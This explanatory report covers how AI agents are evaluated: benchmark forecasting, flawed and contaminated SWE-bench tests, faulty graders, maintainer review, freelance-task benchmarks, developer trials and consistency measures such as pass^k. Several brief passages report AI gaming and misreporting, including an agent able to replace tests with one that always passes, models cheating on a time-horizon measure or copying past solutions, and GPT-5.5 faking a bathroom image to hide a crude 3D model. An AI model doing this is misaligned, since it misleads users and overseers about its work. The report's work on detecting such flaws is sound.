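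This comparison favours the operation scores, because they come from the same conversations as the task scores. Explaining a task's result from the conversation that produced it is easier than predicting the result of a new task. The operation scores also depend on an AI judge, and Guo and colleagues had no independent human check of its labels.

Two other results still suggest that the differences between models are real. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, the models that did better or worse than their short tests predicted were largely the same in both. They also had three models continue from the middle of the same earlier conversations, with the same information and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules more often than GLM-5.2 or Claude Fable 5, even with an added instruction to check the requirements before acting. An unlucky start to the conversation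 therefore can't explain all of its trouble with the bank tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score of the 22 models on AgentVQA but the second-lowest overall operation score at the bank. Agent performance doesn't seem to be a single skill that one exam could track.

PACE's rank correlation of 0.81 is about twice the 0.42 that Guo and colleagues got from short tests in their banking study. This must be partly because PACE selects individual items for each agent benchmark, while the banking study used seven ready-made scores. PACE also had an easier prediction task. When it predicted Claude Opus 4.6, its data already included results for Claude Opus 4.5, and seven other models had an equally close relative among the 14. In the banking study, all three Claude models did better than their short-test scores predicted, so one Claude model's result would have helped predict the others.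 PACE would probably make larger errors on a model family missing from its data.

### Does a forecast carry over to new tasks?

PACE forecasts a model's scores on benchmarks that other models have already taken. Three of the four benchmarks it targets concern software, and all the agent scores come from the same harness. Song and colleagues warn that PACE can't detect a skill that none of its short tests measures, and that its forecasts may be less accurate for a model built or trained in a new way.

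Even a modest change in test conditions can change how models rank. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 496 tasks in searching, programming, reasoning and tool use. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, compares how each model performs with only the tools meant for the task and with the tools for every kind of task, when it has to work out which ones it needs. The benchmark doesn't compare agent performance with exam scores.

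All ten models averaged lower on the same tasks when they had the larger set of tools. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from seventh place to fourth, overtaking both Gemini 2.5 models. The rank correlation between the averages with the smaller and larger sets is 0.73. Even a perfect forecast of the scores with the smaller set would therefore have put several models in the wrong order for the larger set.

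A few models got better at searching because they found a useful tool from another kind of task, which they couldn't do on an exam question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 16.2% to 23.1% on one hard search benchmark.

Li and colleagues also had agents work longer on the same tasks. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, sometimes because the agent abandoned a correct answer. The point at which gains stopped varied by model and type of task. Questions that each take one reply can't easily show how a model will behave after hours of work.

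It therefore seems reasonable to use short items to forecast a new model's score on an established agent benchmark, as long as researchers have fitted the forecast to similar models in a similar harness. One use that Song and colleagues suggest is helping developers decide which versions of a model deserve a full test. None of these studies shows that an MMLU average alone can predict agent benchmark scores, and among the leading models it probably can't. The studies also don't test forecasts for kinds of work that no earlier model had tried, which buyers often want to know about.

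Such forecasts could also stop working once developers rely on them. A developer who knew which 100 items were used to predict SWE-bench Verified scores could train a model on visual puzzles and pictures of web pages. This would raise the model's predicted score for software repair, but might not make it any better at repairing software.

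## Does a high score on a task benchmark mean that real work gets done?

A high score on a task benchmark doesn't reliably show what share of real work a model can do, though people often read it that way. These benchmarks resemble real work much more closely than exams do, but the score is a good guide only if the grading correctly identifies good work and the test includes whatever makes the job hard in practice. Neither is safe to assume, even for SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair.

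### SWE-bench and its replacement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and its tests from the people who fixed the bugs. Some tests were unfair and some reports were too vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on SWE-bench rose quickly. In early 2025, the leading models solved between 40% and 52% of the problems, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites a public leaderboard.

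This score may not mean that the model can repair 19 out of 20 faults in a software company's code. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark by then. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

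The 59.4% applies only to problems that had proved hard for a model. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. That is still well above an earlier estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, no honest score could exceed about 84%. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of the flaws may be less serious than the engineers thought, and a model can sometimes guess what the tests check for. But OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning mentioned a feature that was added to the software only in a later version. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question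 three models from different developers, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds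 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### When the grader is wrong

Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro cause the grader to reject correct work, but some cause it to accept bad work. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often said the main problem was that the tests were so thin that an incomplete repair could pass.

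Errors in both directions don't simply cancel out. Suppose that a model really completes a share *q* of the tasks, and that the grader rejects a share *a* of correct work and accepts a share *b* of bad work. The model's score is then

score = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

If *a* and *b* are both 20%, a model that completes half of the tasks scores 50%, which is correct. A model that completes 90% scores 74%, and one that completes 10% scores 26%, so the 80-point difference between them appears as 48 points. A faulty grader can therefore make a weak model look useful and make progress look slower than it is.

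*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such problems. The first part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The second covers *outcome validity*, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third covers how benchmark makers report their results and admit known flaws.

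Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. The table shows some of the errors they measured, along with one from CVE-Bench, a computer security test they revised as a case study.

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is meant to be impossible | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
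| SWE-Lancer | An agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | The grader tries different numbers but not different data layouts | Score 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Score 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts padded answers and some empty ones | Score 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
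| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the test came out, so the grader's checks broke | Score 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench did better than a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. The 38% and the 100% are scores an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, so they don't show that any published score was inflated by that much. The KernelBench figure is different because it comes from checking programs an AI system had actually written. Models do sometimes exploit such flaws, as the effect of cheating on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed.

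### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what a program does. A project's *maintainers*, the people who look after it, also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions. A programmer offers them a change as a *pull request*, which they can merge into the project or send back.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

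The agent had still done much of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four pull requests acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken. These estimates are rough, the researchers weren't maintainers of the two projects, and the projects have unusually high standards.

For its 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them where each one came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or change their minds, about what is good enough.

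METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that they rejected a little over 60% of those repairs.

Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, but in other cases the repair broke something else or didn't fix the fault. METR also counted a repair as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

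Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the first review. The models might have produced acceptable code if they had also received feedback and a chance to revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

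It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post that reanalyses the data, concludes that acceptance rates had not risen for over a year. Five models are too few to support or rule out that conclusion.

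The study also seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, but both results can be right. OpenAI's figures imply that at least 16% of all the problems have serious flaws. METR had maintainers review some repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid repair. With a sample that small, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%. A repair that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for some other reason.

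### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two benchmarks come closer to measuring whether somebody would pay for the result. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects that clients had bought on the freelance platform Upwork for an average of $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to accompany a voice recording. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects where they rate the agent's work at least as good.

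OpenAI's GDPval (a different test from GDPx) covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts judge whether the model's work or a professional's is better.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Tasks written by experts |
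| Typical work | 3D models, video, design, architecture | Research, documents, spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What the model receives | The brief and the files it needs | A prompt and any files it needs |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | A win or a tie against the professional's work |
| Best score | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, 2026) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

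*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports the 74%, which consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. For newer models, most available results come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, in which another model judges. Claude Opus 5 is rated 1,861 on that version, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, but like the ratings on AA-Briefcase, this isn't a share of tasks.

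The difference between 74% and 21% has several possible causes. The freelance projects take people about four times as long, and they require images, sound and 3D models, which current AI models handle less well than text. But both tests supply a similar amount of context, giving the model one prompt with whatever files it needs and nothing irrelevant. Neither requires the model to discuss the work with a client, and according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the RLI excludes projects that required such discussion.

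Brand and Burnham think GDPval tasks are fairly realistic for freelancing but less so for office work, where a person has to find the right files and know how the company does things. The writer of a GDPval task has already done some of that work, just as the exam writer did when turning the clinic errand into a question about three free times. A model could therefore match professionals on most GDPval tasks and still do poorly on AA-Briefcase, where the requirements are scattered across thousands of emails and messages.

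Scores on the Remote Labor Index have nevertheless risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, or 51 and 50 of the 240 projects. A year earlier, the best agent completed 6.

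Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. A second agent examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The older models might have done better under these conditions too.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It calibrated the agent to match human judgements of earlier models, then used it to judge two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, though its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice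 this, and AI judges have trouble with the same software as the agents they grade. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many projects they can complete.

Unlike on METR's software tasks, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything they did slightly better. They still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

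### Research that the original authors rejected

Some work has no finished version to compare an agent's result with. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave questions from unpublished research papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and had the researchers who wrote those papers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

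The people who judged this work knew the question better than almost anyone, and the agents couldn't find the answers online. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out experiments without producing research that specialists accept. But two cases are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time.

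### Developers with and without AI

In all of these studies, the model works alone, but most people who use AI at work check what it does, correct it and take over when it fails. They can save a lot of time even when the model's own success rate is low, or little time even when it is high.

Suppose that a task takes a developer *T* minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends *c* minutes on writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and she starts again by hand whenever it fails, the expected time is

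time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

She saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If a task would take her an hour, the agent succeeds half the time, and she spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, her expected time is 45 minutes. If harder checking raises those 15 minutes to 35, her expected time is 65 minutes, longer than doing the task herself. She may do better than the formula predicts if she can repair a failed attempt, as with the pull requests that needed 26 minutes of work, or much worse if she misses an error.

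In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the leading models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. Because the assignment was random, the trial is good evidence that AI caused the delay, but it covers only expert developers on projects they knew well, using the tools of early 2025.

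Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. For those ten, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that prohibited AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150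 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

The second trial doesn't show how much faster developers have become, but it suggests that the 19% slowdown is out of date. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is evidence that they find it useful, though people can misjudge how much time it saves.

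### More code, but not as many more releases

Other studies count what developers produce instead of timing their tasks. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests among 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline. This is a much larger change than either of METR's trials found, but it measures output, not time saved. A developer who splits her work into smaller pull requests will submit more of them without doing more work. The count also leaves out the time other people spend reviewing pull requests, and METR's maintainers would have sent back many AI repairs.

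According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One explanation is that much of the additional code is poor or unimportant. But the same pattern could appear even if all of it were good, because writing code is only one part of producing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and agree to release it. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% increase would mean if activity measured speed. If everything else takes as long as before, the time per release falls to

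0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The 36% is a figure chosen to fit, not a measurement, but it is hardly an implausible one. A company in this position would gain little from a model with a higher SWE-bench score, and more from reviewing code faster or from using AI for some of the other steps. Weak growth in releases is therefore poor evidence that the models have failed at coding, just as a doubling of pull requests is poor evidence that customers are getting twice as much software.

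## How should evaluators measure the difference?

A model that answers exam questions well may fail a multi-step task because it lacks a skill the task requires, because it has all the skills but loses track when using them in sequence, or because its results vary between attempts for no visible reason. A single success rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The easiest first step is to repeat the same task, because this requires no new tasks or grader.

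### At least once, or every time

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on serving simulated airline and shop customers, introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. An airline whose agent changes bookings can't pick the best of several attempts, because the agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

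Suppose that an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, and write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the evaluator then averages them over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, there are 56 ways to choose three of them. Four of those choices contain only successes and four contain only failures, so pass^3 is 7% and pass@3 is 93%. Simply cubing the observed 50% would give 12.5% for pass^3, and that shortcut is too high on average.

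Comparing pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, with pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all attempts. If the first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. If the second has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

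According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have completed about 2% on all eight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for this kind of research because its conversations have enough turns for errors to accumulate. But every repeat starts from the same customer request and the same database, so a high pass^k (the rate of success on all k attempts) doesn't show that the agent would cope with a slightly different request.

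### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of consistency. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, wrote 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Family pass@4* gives credit for occasional success within a family, while *family pass^4* requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts.

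The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, with a high of 92.4%. Among the twelve models in the paper's main comparison, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, but family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Family pass^4 therefore still separates the models clearly on questions where family pass@4 is saturated.

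Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that answers correctly 97% of the time gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the mistake looked absurd. They chose the prompts in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models since then. About 73% of the remaining wrong answers involve vision, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

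Each of these prompts takes one reply, so models can be inconsistent even when a task doesn't involve a series of steps. An evaluator has to rule out this kind of inconsistency before attributing a model's failure on a long task to the task's length.

### ShellBench

*ShellBench* tests models on whole errands and repeats each one. The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners published it in November 2026. They sorted about 10.5 million requests to personal AI assistants into groups, and developers built 100 tasks around the common ones. The tasks have a median of 188 files each, and some of the files are out of date or misleading. Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in each of five harnesses, except for one model that couldn't run in one of the harnesses as supplied. The total was 53,100 runs.

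GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It succeeded on 62.5% of attempts (pass@1), and it completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% all three times (pass^3). In a given harness and at a given effort level, Astra therefore completed about half of the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. If every attempt had independently had a 62.5% chance of success, pass@3 would have been 94.7% and pass^3 24.4%.

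*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency with the ratio of pass^k to pass@1. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task would also succeed on all of the next *k* − 1 attempts. The fourth column below gives this ratio for ShellBench, and the last column shows how scores change without the criteria about naming sources.

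| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes after one | pass@1 without source criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% | 61.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | 58.0% |
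| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% | 31.9% |

A successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence for some models than for others. After one success, Astra would probably succeed on two more attempts, while Luna would more often fail at least one of them. Results can also differ by type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work with several stages. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%. In another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded.

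The choice of harness made little difference on average in ShellBench. The five harness averages lay between 42.9% and 45.2%, while the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. But the harness could matter a lot for a particular model. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in the Pi harness and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but 7.6 points behind it in Claude Code, so which of the two is better depends on the harness someone plans to use.

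OpenClaw is also one of the five harnesses, and several of the researchers maintain it. It came first by a hundredth of a point, which is too small a lead to matter. A more serious concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts at 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own.

### The right restaurant and a failing grade

ShellBench uses all-or-nothing grading, which can greatly affect the score on a task with several requirements. In one such task, a user called Zainab wants a short note recommending one restaurant for dinner with three friends that evening. The note should explain why the closest alternatives were rejected and name the exact files that support the decision on budget and timing.

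The agent has 180 files to search. An old web page lists one bistro as open, but according to an email from the same afternoon, it has closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at the farther of its two branches. Another place goes over budget once the service charge is added. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The right choice is Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a table and noted both allergies.

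Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only the criterion for naming sources properly. Without that criterion, the pass rate would rise from 28.6% to 91.0%.

The criterion reflects the user's request for the files, but it requires the agent to name five particular records, and mentioning the booked time and party size doesn't count as naming the booking confirmation. Zainab still gets a good dinner if one record is missing, yet the attempt receives the same grade as it would have if the agent had sent her to the closed bistro, where she couldn't have eaten.

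Missing sources matter much more when somebody else has to check the work. An accountant who receives an expense claim without receipts has to find them herself, which may take as long as preparing the claim. Sources also matter more when an agent is often wrong, because they help the user catch its mistakes. Here, fewer than 2% of attempts ended with the wrong restaurant.

Removing the source criteria from the whole benchmark shrinks Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder Full from 11.3 points to 2.1 and moves the Codex harness from fourth place to first. Much of the original difference in scores therefore came from how well the agents documented their work.

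Strict grading is easier to defend for safety. In another ShellBench task, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a time at a clinic but mustn't reveal the entry in its reply. If it does, getting everything else right doesn't undo the disclosure. Of 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness, 2,589 failed at least one for safety, and an average of all the criteria would hide most of those failures. The safety labels still need care, since an answer that says nothing about a child's school pickup fails a safety criterion but could equally be called incomplete.

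A sensible compromise is to decide before the runs which criteria are essential and which only improve the result. Deciding afterwards would make it too easy to drop whichever criterion a favoured model had failed. After the runs, the evaluator can report three figures: the share of runs that meet all the essential criteria, the share that meet every criterion, and the average share of criteria met.

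All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a run has met, a perfect run with nine criteria has a 17% chance of failing. When people reviewed a sample of ShellBench's judgements on single criteria, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures. In a separate check, the automatic judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Such noise lowers pass^3 in particular, because an agent that does the same good work three times can still be marked as failing once.

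### The same eight moves at three lengths

Running a task repeatedly shows whether an agent fails consistently, but not whether it fails because the task is long. To find that out, an evaluator can test the same model in the same harness on each part of the task separately and then on the whole task.

In a hypothetical example, the user in the clinic errand now has to move eight appointments, and each new time limits the choices for the next. The evaluator builds ten such errands for ten imaginary users. She first turns each of the 80 moves into a written question that supplies all the facts, as an exam writer would. The model answers 79 correctly.

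She then has the agent carry out the same moves in three ways, with four attempts each time:

- One move per run, starting from a calendar and mailbox in which all earlier moves are correct.
- Four moves per run, with a corrected calendar and mailbox at the halfway point.
- All eight moves in one unbroken run.

Each shorter run covers one piece of the task. The evaluator multiplies the success rates from these runs to estimate how often the AI would complete the whole task if its success on each piece didn't depend on the earlier pieces.

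| Errand | Eight single moves, multiplied | Two halves, multiplied | Whole errand: successes in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% each | 100% each | 4 each |
| D | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| E and F | 100% each | 75% each | 2 each |
| G | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| H | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| I | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| J | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 50% |

The agent completes 310 of the 320 single moves, or 97%, but only half of the whole errands. In the table, 25 of the 50 points lost come from moves that the agent gets wrong even on their own. In errand J, for example, one move fails in all four attempts, perhaps because the agent can't operate that clinic's website. Making the agent better at long tasks wouldn't help it complete J.

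The agent loses the other 25 points only when it has to make the moves in a row. Since every version contains the same moves, harder content can't explain this loss. It could come from the longer history in the agent's context, or from early mistakes that affect later moves. To separate the two, the evaluator could correct the calendar at the halfway point but leave the full record of the first four moves in the context. If the agent then does as well as it did with a fresh start, the early mistakes probably caused the loss.

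An agent that corrects its earlier mistakes could complete the whole task more often than the product of its per-step success rates would suggest.

Many evaluators can't build tasks that differ only in length, so they have to compare different tasks of different lengths. *Beyond pass@1* does this by measuring how pass^k falls from groups of shorter tasks to groups of longer ones. This approach is closer to real work, but the longer tasks may also contain harder parts.

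### Finding the first error

A success rate doesn't show where a run went wrong, so evaluators also have to read the records of the runs. The share of steps they count as correct depends on their labeling rules. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Under their rule, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to something unrelated.

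In the original clinic errand, the agent that missed the follow-up meeting had a step accuracy of nine out of ten. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, only four steps would count as correct: opening the calendar, finding the confirmation email, opening the booking and requesting other times. Choosing Tuesday and every step after it would count as harmful. Because the same run can produce both figures, evaluators have to state which rule they used.

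A high share of correct steps can also be misleading when runs end early. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up before making more mistakes. Evaluators can learn more by recording where the first harmful error occurs, whether the agent notices it and whether the agent repairs it.

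Suppose the evaluator reads the 40 unbroken runs and finds a harmful error in 28 of them. The agent notices the error in 14 of those runs (50%) and repairs it in 8 of the 14 (57%). Those 8 runs and the 12 error-free runs make up the 20 successes in the table. A final comparison of the calendar with the confirmation emails might help in the 14 runs where the agent doesn't notice the error. In the 6 runs where it notices the error but can't repair it, perhaps because the clinic has already given away the old appointment, a check at the end comes too late, so the check has to happen before the booking.

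Neutral steps, such as opening an irrelevant email or meeting a broken link, should have their own label. Fan and colleagues found that AI judges had trouble telling these steps from errors and tended to give positive labels. Three AI models agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of the steps, while two experts working independently agreed with each other on 89%. An evaluator can use an AI judge to find runs worth reading, but it seems too early for AI judges to replace human review entirely.

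### How much can ten errands show?

The 40 unbroken runs had a success rate of 50%. They come from only ten errands, and repeated attempts at the same errand tend to have the same result, so the 95% confidence interval should be wider than the range of about 35% to 65% that 40 independent runs would give.

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a simple remedy that treats the task as the unit. For the ten errands, a program would do the following:

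1. Draw ten errands at random from the ten, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all four attempts at each errand it has drawn, and calculate the success rate.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the constructed data, this gives an interval from about 25% to 75%. Even a hundred attempts at each errand would narrow it by only about two points at each end, because most of the uncertainty comes from which errands the evaluator chose. With 40 different errands and one attempt at each, the interval would be about 35% to 65%. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to weigh more tasks, which improve the estimate of the success rate, against more attempts per task, which improve the estimate of consistency.

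A comparison can be more precise than the separate rates when both rates come from the same tasks. The average for single moves was 25 points higher than for whole errands. If the program draws the same errands for both and calculates the difference each time, the interval for that difference is about 10 to 40 points. If the two averages had come from different sets of errands, the interval would be about −8 to 58 points. That range includes zero, so length might have made no difference. Comparing two models on the same tasks has the same advantage.

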